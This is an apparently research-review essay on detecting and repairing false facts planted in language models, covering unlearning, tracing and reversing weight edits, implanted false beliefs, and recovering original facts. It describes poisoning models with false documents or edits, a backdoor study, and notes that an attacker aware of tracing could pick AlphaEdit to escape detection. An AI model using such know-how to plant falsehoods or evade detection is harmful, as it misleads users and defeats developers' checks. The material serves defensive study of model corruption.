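Counter-training means training the model further on documents that state the true fact. It needs no special method. In experiments by Churina and colleagues, few answers turned false when 10 per cent of the documents were false. If the order of the documents made no difference, a developer would need 4,500 true documents to dilute 500 false ones to that share. Order probably does matter, since later training can overwrite earlier training, so fewer might be enough. Churina and colleagues left open whether clean text can turn a false answer back into a true one.

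Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that weakened only slowly under clean training, but their clean text didn't contradict the backdoor in the way that true documents about Paris would contradict the false claim. Counter-training can also lower general ability if the true documents are narrow and repetitive, as they were in Churina and colleagues' control run.

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make chosen text less probable. Qiu and colleagues explain that it often harms general ability, because much of the chosen text has nothing to do with the knowledge to be removed. In the sentence "The capital of France is Marseille", for instance, only the last word is false, but gradient ascent also makes the words before it less probable. Some methods therefore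 select the important word pieces or count them more heavily. Others limit how far the model can move from a reference copy, or train it to give a substitute response.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that editing aims for a particular new answer, while unlearning only has to remove the old one. Unlearning a wrong answer therefore may not restore the right one. After the update in the earlier example, the probability of Paris was 0.20 and that of Marseille 0.40. Suppose unlearning reduces Marseille to 0.01 and all other answers grow in proportion. Paris rises to 0.33, just over half of its original 0.60, but the log-likelihood difference rises to ln 33, or about 3.5, compared with 2.485 before the update. A developer who checked only this difference would think the fact was stronger than before the update, although the model would give some other answer about two times in three.

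The word "unlearning" also covers two different aims. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular documents, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that those documents are examples of. The ideal result of untraining is a model trained from scratch on all the training text except the documents the developer wants to remove. For unlearning, the ideal training text would also exclude every other document that expresses the same concept.

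Suppose an update contained 5,000 documents naming Marseille as the capital of France, and the developer has found 500 of them. Perfect untraining would leave the model as if it had never seen those 500, but it might well still answer Marseille because of the other 4,500. Unlearning is meant to generalise to the documents the developer missed. But as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge, a set of examples doesn't uniquely define the concept behind them. Given the 500 documents, an unlearning algorithm could remove just the false claim or everything the model knows about the capital, including that it is Paris.

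If the developer has found all the false documents, untraining is closer to the repair the developer needs. A model never trained on them would presumably still answer "Paris", so approximating that model would restore the right answer as well as remove the wrong one.

### Finding an edit in the weights

These repairs require the developer to know which fact is wrong or which documents caused the error. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to repair a model without knowing either. They assume that someone has used an editing method to insert a falsehood into the model. The investigator in this scenario has the edited weights, but doesn't have the original version of the changed matrix or any question that would reveal the edit.

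Their tracing method, EditScope, is meant to recover the planted answer. Its input is always the same five invented word pieces, which start with random vectors and carry no information about the edit. The researchers insert an edited matrix into the model and train the other weights in one layer until the model outputs the planted answer. They repeat this with 600 matrices, each containing a different edit, so the model learns to produce the planted answer based on the matrix. They then test it on matrices that weren't used in training.

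The method recovered the planted answer from ROME edits in 99 per cent of cases in GPT2-XL, 98 per cent in GPT-J, 96 per cent in Llama 3 8B and 91 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was between 87 and 99.7 per cent on relations missing from the training examples, such as a person's employer when the examples covered only birthplaces and languages. Youssef and colleagues attribute this success mainly to overfitting by the editing method, which gives the planted answer an excessively high probability.

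That explanation fits the results for other methods. EditScope recovered 91 per cent of the answers planted by MEMIT in Qwen2.5-7B and 66 per cent in Mistral 7B. It recovered fewer than 3 per cent of those planted by AlphaEdit, which makes the planted answer less prominent. An attacker who knew about tracing could therefore choose AlphaEdit.

The experiment is also easier than the situation it represents. Each of the 600 training matrices was the original matrix plus one edit, so making them required the original model. An investigator who had that model could compare it with the edited one and subtract the edit directly. An investigator without the original model could add further edits to the suspect matrix and train on those, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

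EditScope recovers only the answer. A separate classifier predicts the relation, such as "native language" or "place of birth", from a compressed version of the matrix. With 30 possible relations, it was right for 65 per cent of edits in GPT2-XL and 27 per cent in Llama 3 8B, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing. Knowing that an edit changed a native language to French narrows the search considerably, but the investigator still has to find out which person the edit was about.

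Youssef and colleagues also looked for signs that a matrix has been edited. In the two GPT models, more than 80 per cent of the rows in a ROME update point the same way, so adding the update makes the rows of the matrix much more alike. For one relation in GPT2-XL, their average similarity increased more than 175-fold. This sign is missing in Llama 3 8B, where about half the rows of the update point one way and half the opposite way.

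### Removing the largest components

The reversal method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The u's and v's are vectors of length one, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the size of each piece, with the largest first. A ROME edit is a rank-one piece. If the edit is large enough, the first piece of the edited matrix should resemble it, so Youssef and colleagues delete the first k pieces. This requires no training or information about the edited fact.

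The resemblance was very strong in GPT2-XL, where the rows of the first piece and of the edit had a maximum cosine similarity of 0.98. The maximum similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the edit was spread over several of the first pieces. The table shows the results for 310 edited facts per model. An answer counts as restored if the next token matches the original model's.

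| Model | Restored, one piece removed | Restored, best result | Pieces removed for best result | Planted answer remains at best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

In GPT-J, about 18 per cent of the answers at the best setting were neither the planted answer nor the original one, so the method is better at removing an edit than at restoring the original answer.

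A toy case shows why. Start with the 3 × 3 identity matrix and let an edit add 5 to its first entry:

| | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the edit | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest piece removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table lists the diagonal entries, and all others are zero. The singular values after the edit are 6, 1 and 1. Deleting the largest piece removes the edit's 5, but also the 1 that was there before. The vector (1, 0, 0), which the original matrix returned unchanged, now produces only zeros. The decomposition can't separate the 5 from the 1 because both lie in the same direction.

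An edit can also be smaller than what was already in the matrix. If the original diagonal is 10, 1, 1 and the edit adds 5 to the second entry, the diagonal becomes 10, 6, 1. Removing the largest piece, the 10, destroys original content and leaves the edit in place. Removing the edit requires removing the second-largest piece, the 6, as well. Something similar may explain why removing one piece achieved so little in Llama 3 8B.

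Real matrices have thousands of pieces, so losing a few does less damage than in the toy case. After reversal, the average KL divergence from the original model's next-word probabilities fell from 11.6 to 0.2 in GPT-J and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. On six general language tests, edited Llama 3 8B models did about as well after reversal as before it. The comparison didn't include the original model, so it shows only that reversal did no further harm.

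Youssef and colleagues report each model's success rate at its best k, after trying all values up to 15. An investigator who didn't know the edited fact couldn't choose k by checking the answers, although most models did nearly as well at neighbouring values. A larger problem is that matching one word piece is a weak test. The original Llama model completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and after reversal it continued with "for the New York Jets". This counts as a success because both begin with "for". The method also restores the model's original answer even if it was false or didn't state the fact at all, as when GPT2-XL gave a release on DVD instead of a television network.

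Edits by other methods were mostly harder to reverse. The best reversal rates for MEMIT were 55 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 75 per cent in Mistral 7B. For AlphaEdit they were 81 per cent in GPT2-XL and 64 per cent in Llama 3 8B, but the Llama result required removing 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows has at most 4,096 pieces, so this discarded the largest pieces, more than half of the total. For MEND, which trains a second network to compute edits, removing one piece restored more than 70 per cent of the answers in both GPT models, but removing two reduced the rate in GPT-J to 11 per cent.

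The researchers also reversed 1,000 edits at a time. The rates hardly changed for AlphaEdit, but for MEMIT they fell to 47 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent in Mistral 7B.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Removing the largest pieces reverses every edit at once, including useful ones. Jiang and colleagues wanted to reverse only selected edits. Their method needs a list of the subjects and relations to restore, so someone must already have detected the harmful edits. They leave detection to other methods and don't test how detection errors would affect the repair.

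They begin with the same decomposition but keep all the pieces. In the largest 256 pieces for GPT2-XL, or the largest 512 for the other models, they multiply every entry of the u and v vectors by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1, so a gate near 0 nearly removes its entry. They then rescale each vector to its original length. If each edit depends on only some of the entries, the right gates could shrink one edit and spare the others.

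Training sets the gates and leaves all other weights alone. It minimises

λ₁ × (difference from the reference model on the selected facts) + λ₂ × (change at other positions)

The reference model is the edited model with all those large pieces removed, used as a substitute for the missing original. The first term is the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities of the reference model and the repaired model. The second term discourages changes anywhere except at the last word piece of the subject, where ROME and similar methods write their edits. The formula doesn't directly protect the other edits, because the method assumes they are unknown.

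Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits with ROME and then tried to reverse 50 of them. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of those 50 facts for which the repaired model's next word piece matched the original model's. The second is the percentage of the other edits for which the repaired model still gave the edited answer.

| Facts and repair | GPT2-XL | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
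| CounterFact, all large pieces removed | 95 / 21 | 84 / 31 | 79 / 31 |
| CounterFact, answers written back | 85 / 85 | 81 / 94 | 76 / 91 |
| CounterFact, selective reversal | 96 / 74 | 84 / 90 | 76 / 84 |
| ZsRE, all large pieces removed | 99 / 4 | 97 / 37 | 79 / 4 |
| ZsRE, answers written back | 99 / 47 | 97 / 77 | 61 / 86 |
| ZsRE, selective reversal | 97 / 77 | 95 / 93 | 73 / 87 |

Selective reversal kept far more of the other edits than removing all the large pieces did. Compared with writing the answers back, it kept more of the other edits on ZsRE but fewer on CounterFact.

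The first results also overstate how well the repair worked, particularly on CounterFact. Before any repair, the edited models already matched the original on 21 to 31 per cent of the selected facts, because the researchers tested with paraphrases that the edits didn't fully affect. They had also trained the gates on paraphrases. When they tested with the exact wording of the edits, selective reversal restored only 59, 49 and 46 per cent of the CounterFact answers in the three models. On ZsRE, it restored 71, 80 and 56 per cent. Before repair, the edited models had matched the original on at most 5 per cent of these CounterFact prompts, so the repair did weaken the edits, but many still worked when prompted with their exact wording.

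Edits spread over several layers were harder to separate. After 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact in Llama 3 8B, selective reversal restored 59 per cent of the selected answers and kept 55 per cent of the other edits. After 1,000 edits, these figures fell to 30 and 28 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that edits overlap more as their number grows, so shrinking one damages others.

### Why ordinary training may be harder to undo

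Youssef et al. and Jiang et al. tested reversal only on facts that editing methods had changed. A ROME edit adds one rank-one piece to one matrix, and even MEMIT changes only a few layers. Continual pre-training usually adjusts all the weights in every layer, over thousands of steps, while the model learns about many other subjects. There is no obvious reason for a false fact from such an update to be among the largest pieces of any matrix.

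Indirect evidence suggests that when ordinary training stores a new fact, the resulting weight change often won't be prominent. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest weight changes from an update, the model still knew the new text. They removed individual entries of the update, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of experiments that remove pieces of the whole matrix. But their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary training stores a new fact mainly in its largest changes. AlphaEdit's results also show that tracing and reversing a change quickly become difficult as the change becomes less prominent, even if an editing method made it.

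Unlike the investigator in these studies, a developer repairing their own update normally still has the old weights. The developer can therefore decompose the update instead of the whole updated matrix. In the first toy case, the update consists of a single 5, and removing it restores the original identity matrix exactly. The developer can also train the gates to match the old model's answers instead of those of a damaged reference model.

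The remaining problem is separating the false fact from everything else the model learned from the update. Selective reversal did this fairly well with 100 ROME edits but much less well with 1,000 edits made by other methods, and a real update may change far more facts than that. A direct test would be to train a model on known falsehoods mixed with ordinary news, apply the gates to the update, and measure how many old answers came back and how much of the news the model retained.

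## How deep does a change go, and does the original fact survive it?

How much repair a changed fact needs depends on whether the update outweighed the old fact or overwrote it. If the update only outweighed it, the weights can still produce "Paris" but now favour "Marseille", and a small edit, a few documents or even a different prompt might bring "Paris" back. If the update overwrote it, nothing in the weights sets Paris apart from other French cities, and the developer would have to supply the answer again, from text or from an older version of the model.

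A developer also needs to know how widely the model uses the false answer. The model may give it only when asked directly, or may use it wherever it is relevant. It could use the false answer widely and still retain the original fact, so how far the change reaches and whether the fact survives need separate evidence.

### Four kinds of false claim

Slocum and colleagues studied how far a false claim spreads, which they call belief depth. A claim is deep if the model treats it like something it learned in pre-training, which means using it in related tasks, keeping to it when challenged, and representing it internally much as it represents true statements. They tested 24 false claims in four groups.

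| Group | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
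| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science |

The researchers implanted each claim in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three ways: prompting, knowledge editing and synthetic document finetuning. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective set. For knowledge editing, they split the description of each false world into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit to each.

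### Using the claim in other tasks

Three tests measured whether the models used a claim when not asked about it directly. For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, a downstream task was to write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications asked for temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery. For a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from plausible assumptions, the models had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the true fact or the false one, and the researchers left out unclear cases.

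Prompted models and models trained on documents usually applied the false claims, although much less often in downstream tasks when the claim was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't apply them. One false claim was that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, an effect supposedly discovered by an invented researcher, Dr Elena Marconi. When asked to improve a trading program, the document-trained model built the effect into its code and cited Marconi's research. The edited model mentioned Fibonacci price levels, which real traders use, but not the invented effect.

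The document-trained models read the false claims only in English, yet gave the false answers about equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. In the much smaller models that Churina and colleagues trained, the planted answers carried over poorly to Russian. Model size and the variety of the documents could both explain the difference.

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it works best when the subject and answer are short and close together. The exact margin of a state referendum, for example, is hard to state in that form. If the researchers cut the context, the model couldn't connect the separate edits, and if they kept it, the edit attached to the whole phrase instead of the subject. Making many differently worded edits for each claim didn't reliably help.

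### Holding on to the claim under pressure

In August 2022, 59 per cent of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. One of the false claims in the study was that the amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent. The researchers told the models they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In the published examples, the document-trained model still repeated the false result, while the prompted and edited models gave the true one.

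The researchers also asked models to find the error in a text that supported the false claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Document-trained models maintained most claims in both tests and sometimes argued that Claude was wrong, while prompted models often abandoned them. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, a model told to pretend that a claim was true abandoned it far more readily than a document-trained model, at least for subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff.

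Egregious claims were brittle even after document training. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers presented complete true and false descriptions side by side, egregious claims held up poorly against the true ones, whether they came from documents or a prompt.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably expose the false claims. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to 1,200 word pieces, beyond which it only repeated itself. It switched between the true and false versions while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases, and on the more plausible claims it usually switched from true to false. Larger models, with up to 72 billion weights, held the claims at least as firmly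 as smaller ones. A developer therefore can't rely on a more capable model to detect that an update taught it something false.

Document-trained models gave up the false claim much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search that returned the false account swayed the original model about as strongly, even though that model had learned the true fact. The true answers in this test therefore show that models defer to text in the prompt, not that the old fact had survived.

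### What the activations reveal about depth

Slocum and colleagues fitted ordinary truth probes on each changed model, using general-knowledge questions, and counted how often a probe scored the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. This happened for most claims, except the most egregious ones, after both document training and prompting.

The probe scored the original fact as false after prompting. But a prompt changes no weights, so the fact was certainly still stored, and the model returned to it when challenged. A probe reading of "false" after an update is therefore no evidence that the update erased the fact.

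In a stricter test, researchers checked whether any linear probe could distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They fitted probes on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. They included implanted truths so that a probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising synthetic training. After document training, the probes still detected most of the falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

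Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a false claim with a probe doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe could have picked up a trace of the documents' surprised wording. Failing to detect a false claim is more informative, because it means the probes found no general direction that separated it from true statements.

### What shallow edits mean for repair

These results suggest that a one-line edit may not be enough to repair a fact. Documents about baking at 450 °F also teach a model why the high temperature is supposed to help and what follows from it. Changing the answer back to 350 °F may leave those related beliefs in place. In that case, the model would answer the direct question correctly but still write oven software for 450 °F.

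A repair has one advantage over the edits in this experiment, because it restores a true claim that fits much of what the model learned in pre-training. Plausible claims are easier to implant, so restoring a true claim might go deeper than implanting a false one, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test this.

A deep repair doesn't necessarily require a large change to the weights. Rank-one adapters, the smallest possible, implanted claims poorly after one pass through the 40,000 documents but strongly after ten. AlphaEdit's changes may have stayed shallow because the method computed them from isolated sentences, not because they were small. A developer could therefore train a small adapter on varied true documents and expect a deeper repair than a single edit would give.

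A developer could test how deep a repair goes by implanting a falsehood through training documents, repairing it, and comparing the repaired model with the model from before the falsehood. The table adapts the tests above to the cake example and adds a test for whether the falsehood returns after a later update.

| Test of the repaired model | Sign of a shallow repair |
|---|---|
| Ask for the usual baking temperature in several wordings | Some wordings still produce 450 °F |
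| Ask for the default settings of a smart oven | The code uses 450 °F |
| Ask which safety rules a bakery needs | The rules assume hotter ovens |
| Ask for a bakery's yearly energy cost | The calculation assumes hotter ovens |
| Have another model argue for 450 °F over four turns | The repaired model gives way more often than the original did |
| Train on a few more false documents | The answer flips after fewer documents than the original model needed |

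The comparison with the original model is essential, because an untouched model also makes mistakes in energy estimates and sometimes loses arguments.

### Forgetting that retraining on other facts reverses

The best-controlled evidence that old facts can survive comes from models that seemed to have forgotten them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people and gave each a birthday, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 people it had not seen before.

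In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model from throughout training, retrained each on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that half returned to almost 100 per cent for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent for the copy from the end. This test required the whole answer to match, so it was stricter than the one that showed the drop, which checked only the first word piece.

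The researchers had made up all the birthdays, so retraining on one person's provides no information about another's. The model must therefore have kept nearly all the old facts but lost the ability to produce them when asked. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to the early training steps, which largely reversed the changes that had taught the model to answer the old questions.

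Based on this explanation, they froze the layers nearest the input, where they had found much of the disruption. That raised accuracy on the old questions from 11 to as much as 44 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for elastic weight consolidation and 77 per cent for replaying a fifth of the old data. Freezing can also hinder new learning. When Llama 3 8B learned 10,000 edited facts in ten stages, freezing its lowest layer after the first stage raised the success rate from 62 to 71 per cent, but freezing three layers lowered it to 56 per cent.

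The experiment tested forgetting and not corruption, because the new questions were about new people and never gave an old person a different birthday. A reminder of the answer format wouldn't necessarily correct a model that answers "Marseille", since that model still knows how to answer a question about a capital. The study does show that a large fall in accuracy can leave the facts almost untouched. A developer who finds many missing answers after an update should therefore try a little retraining on other questions before concluding that the facts are lost.

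### Recovering an edited answer through the prompt

Deliberately replacing a fact is closer to corruption. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the original facts without changing any of the model's weights. Their method, MEMENTO, places 16 trained vectors before a question, where the model would normally receive vectors for word pieces. The same 16 vectors are used for every question, so they can't simply contain the answer to each.

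The researchers made 1,000 edits to a model and trained the vectors to bring back the original answers. Part of the training error directly compares the original answer with the edited one:

preference error = −log σ(2[ℓ(original) − ℓ(edited)] − 0.5)

Here ℓ is an answer's average log probability per word piece, and σ is the same function as in the truth probes. In the earlier example, the log-likelihood difference after the update was −0.693, which gives an error of 2.03 if each city is one word piece. If the vectors restored the old difference of 2.485, the error would fall to 0.01. Other parts of the training error reward the original answer itself, keep the predictions close to the original model's, and limit the effect on unrelated text.

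The researchers then tested the vectors on 1,000 other edited facts. Across GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's in 80 per cent of cases. Vectors trained on one editing method also worked on the others, usually with only slightly lower success. A version made of 16 ordinary word pieces, which anyone could type, recovered 49 per cent.

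Measurements inside the models suggest that the added vectors bypass the edit instead of removing it. These vectors changed the keys to which a MEMIT edit responds so much that the edit's contribution shrank by 64 to 87 per cent, depending on the model. However, the contribution shrank about as much for facts that the method failed to recover, so bypassing the edit wasn't enough to bring back the answer.

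These results make it likely that many edits leave the old association usable. However, a match with the original model counts as a success even if the original model was wrong, so the 80 per cent figure isn't the share of true facts that survived. The added vectors also raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models from 36 to 55 per cent, so some of the apparent recovery may come from a general improvement in how the model completes factual sentences.

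Two of the results are also hard to reconcile. In an unedited Llama 3 8B, vectors trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of completions that began with the standard answer from 29 to 72 per cent, so they must have changed the opening words for at least 43 per cent of the prompts. Yet the edited model with such vectors reportedly matched the top prediction of the unedited model without them 84 per cent of the time. Both figures can be correct if the two tests used different prompts. If they used the same prompts, the definition of a match must have been looser than the paper states.

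Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove that the old knowledge remains intact in a particular internal representation. They also had no control model that had never known the facts, so they can't rule out that some of the recovered answers were guesses. For example, a person's name often suggests their native language, so vectors trained to favour the more likely answer over the edited one could produce the correct language from the name alone.

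### Facts that others still imply

An answer can also come back because related facts imply it. To study this, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tried to remove 200 facts that Llama 3 8B knew and 200 that Qwen2.5-7B knew, using five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent. They then asked each model about related facts, following connections up to three steps from the subject of the removed fact, and kept the statements that the model still affirmed with reasonable confidence.

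A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read only these statements and rated from 0 to 5 how well they supported the removed fact. The researchers measured the effect of unlearning as

effectiveness = average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before

A fall from 5 to 3 gives an effectiveness of 0.4. Taking related facts into account lowered the measured effectiveness by at least 20 per cent in most cases, compared with using only the model's response to the removed fact. For SCRUB, a method that uses the original model as a teacher, it fell from 0.72 to 0.52 in one of the Qwen experiments.

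In one example, the researchers removed the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model became uncertain about this fact, but still affirmed that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The rating model inferred the removed fact from these two statements, which make it plausible but don't prove it, since a company can own buildings by many architects.

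The study therefore shows that someone could work out a removed fact, but not that the model still stores it. o4-mini also made the inference, so the unlearned model might not have made it by itself. Still, being able to infer the original fact could help a developer restore it. For example, if an update changes the model's answer for the capital of France to Marseille, but the model still places the French president's official residence in Paris, the conflict is evidence that the capital is Paris.

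The same connections can hinder a repair. If a developer unlearns the claim about baking at 450 °F but leaves the false reasons for it, what remains in the model may still support the claim. Wei and colleagues found that the gentler unlearning methods, which preserved most neighbouring facts, also tended to preserve the statements from which the removed fact could be inferred. To repair a corrupted fact, a developer would need to remove the false support and keep the true support, but these methods don't distinguish between the two.

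### Changes that resist reversal

The evidence that some original facts don't survive is weaker than it appears. The correlation that Churina and colleagues cite doesn't show that strongly flipped facts are hard to restore, and another intervention might have restored the facts that their activation patching did not.

Document-trained beliefs are better evidence of resistance. Instructions to doubt the claim, arguments against it and longer reasoning all failed to bring back most of the original answers. These methods easily recovered the truth from prompted models, in which the old fact was certainly present, so they can detect a surviving fact in at least some conditions. Their failure after document training makes it less likely that the original fact is easy to recover. It doesn't show that the original is gone, because none of these studies tried MEMENTO's trained vectors on a document-trained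 belief.

There are also signs that a model can keep the old fact alongside the new claim. Besides the model that used the inverse cube law and then rejected it, a Qwen model reasoned that 350 °F was common advice for baking cakes before choosing 450 °F. At least some of the original information seems to have survived in both cases. But the Qwen model could have relearned the 350 °F figure from the false documents, which might have mentioned it as a common mistake.

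A falsehood's plausibility probably affects both how easily the original fact can be restored and whether probes can detect the falsehood. A falsehood that contradicts basic science has many true facts around it that can help restore the original. A false report of a minor event has very few related facts, and it was also among the claims that the probes couldn't distinguish from the truth. Obscure facts may therefore be the hardest to recover, and they are also the ones a developer is least likely to monitor.

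### The control that separates storage from a guess

To show that a model has stored an answer, a researcher needs a control model that never learned the answer but otherwise has the same design and training. Both models should go through the same recovery procedure. If the control produces the right answer just as often, the procedure or the remaining facts supplied it, so the evidence of storage is only how much more often the model succeeds than the control.

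A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share s of the facts survives and the procedure always recovers them, while the model guesses the lost ones correctly at the control's rate g. The total recovery rate is then r = s + (1 − s)g, so

s = (r − g) / (1 − g)

With a recovery rate of 80 per cent, a control score of 20 per cent would imply that 75 per cent of the facts had survived, while a control score of 60 per cent would imply that only 50 per cent had. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, invented birthdays kept the guessing rate close to zero, so nearly all of the 96 per cent recovery came from facts the model still stored. No comparable figure exists for MEMENTO.

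Researchers can't easily obtain a capable language model that has never read that Paris is the capital of France, so they can use invented facts and two models that serve as controls for each other. They could teach one copy of a model that a fictional chemist was born in 1952 and another copy that she was born in 1967, and do the same for many other people. Both copies would then train on identical text giving her birth year as 1980, until both answered 1980. Finally, the researchers would apply the same recovery method to both copies, having trained it only on facts about other people.

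If the first copy returned to 1952 and the second to 1967, the difference could only come from what each had stored before training on the false text. Light repair could then realistically work for corrupted facts as well as forgotten ones. If both copies gave the same year, or years unrelated to what they had first learned, the method would have recovered no trace of the original fact. If enough different methods failed in this way, it would be reasonable to conclude that the false text had overwritten the fact, and that the developer needs the data or the older version of the model to restore it.

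## How can a wrong change be told from a right one?

Before restoring an old answer, a developer has to decide whether it is still correct. Suppose a monitor detects that a model that used to name Olaf Scholz as the chancellor of Germany now names Friedrich Merz. Youssef and colleagues use this change as an example of a correct update, since Merz succeeded Scholz in 2025. But the log-likelihood difference between the two names would have changed in the same way if Scholz were still in office and the new training text were false.

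A test that uses only the old model, the new model and the training text cannot reliably tell a wrong change from a right one. Suppose a developer trains a model on articles about Merz taking office. The same articles, used in the same way, would produce the same updated model whether they were true or forged, so the test would give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Contradictions with other facts in the model can expose a false capital of France, but a forged election result may contradict only the name of the previous winner.

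Every approach to keeping a model's facts right therefore depends on an outside standard of truth. Without one, a developer can't choose which text to filter out, which answers to protect from an update or which answer to write back. Truth probes depend on one too, because researchers fit them on statements that people have labelled true or false. Model diffing finds changes but doesn't show whether they are right or wrong.

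The standard also has to include dates. After a good update, the model should give Merz as the current chancellor of Germany and Scholz as the chancellor in 2023. A monitor that tests only "the chancellor of Germany", with no date, would miss a model that now gives Merz for both.

### Facts that should never change

The simplest standard is a list of facts that don't change, such as atomic numbers and the dates of past events. If the list is correct, any change away from a listed answer is an error, and nobody has to track current events to identify it. The list doesn't cover facts that do change, such as officeholders, populations and prices, and it may include some that its makers wrongly thought were permanent.

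A fixed answer key goes out of date as facts change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took five popular tests of factual knowledge, picked out the questions whose answers can change, and compared the stored answers with current ones from the web. By July 2025, between 24 and 64 per cent of the stored answers to those questions were out of date, depending on the test. One test from 2023 still lists China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

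The researchers also put the questions to eight models. Between 8 and 24 per cent of the answers were up to date but counted as wrong under the old answer key. A developer who monitored an update with such a key would mistake some legitimate changes for corruption and might restore the outdated answers.

### Databases that record dates

Wikidata, a public database maintained by volunteers alongside Wikipedia, stores many facts with a start date and an end date, so a program can look up who was German chancellor on a given day. The program can also compare two snapshots of the database. If the entry changed from Scholz to Merz between them, the same change in the model's answer is probably legitimate. If the entry stayed the same, the model's new answer is probably wrong.

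However, many of the database changes found by comparing snapshots don't reflect a change in the world. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built 506,035 questions from facts that were new or different in Wikidata between February and July 2024. Many of the facts with dates predated that period. One question is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, a mathematician and poet born in the eleventh century, long before modern doctorates existed. An edit to an entry like this may correct an error or introduce one.

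The researchers also left out entries with several answers for the same subject and relation, because a program can't easily mark questions about them. A monitor with this rule would never check a country's official languages or a person's children.

The database may also share errors with the training text. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes contradictions within English Wikipedia, which developers use as training text and researchers use as a source of correct answers for tests. If a false statement enters Wikipedia and spreads to Wikidata, the model could learn it too, and the monitor would then classify the error as a legitimate update.

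### Independent sources and human reviewers

A developer could instead accept a change only when several independent sources support it. If three sources each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about a claim, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but 10 per cent if two of them copied the third. It is often unclear where a web page's claims came from, so copied or mass-produced articles can pass for independent sources. This rule also delays updates about news that only one outlet has reported, and rejects many obscure facts that have only one original source.

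Human reviewers can notice that two articles share an origin, or that an article is correct but old. They are slow, though, and they don't always agree. In the study of ageing tests, Jiang and colleagues had reviewers check whether 105 retrieved answers matched the evidence behind them. The reviewers judged 89.5 per cent of the answers accurate, with a kappa of 0.6. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

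κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each accept 89.5 per cent of the answers, they will agree on about 81 per cent by chance. A kappa of 0.6 then means that they agreed on 92 or 93 per cent and disagreed on about eight of the 105. The task was fairly easy, because the evidence was already in front of them. The result also means that about one in ten of the "current" answers was unreliable, so the study's shares of outdated answers are approximate.

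### How many alarms a reviewer would face

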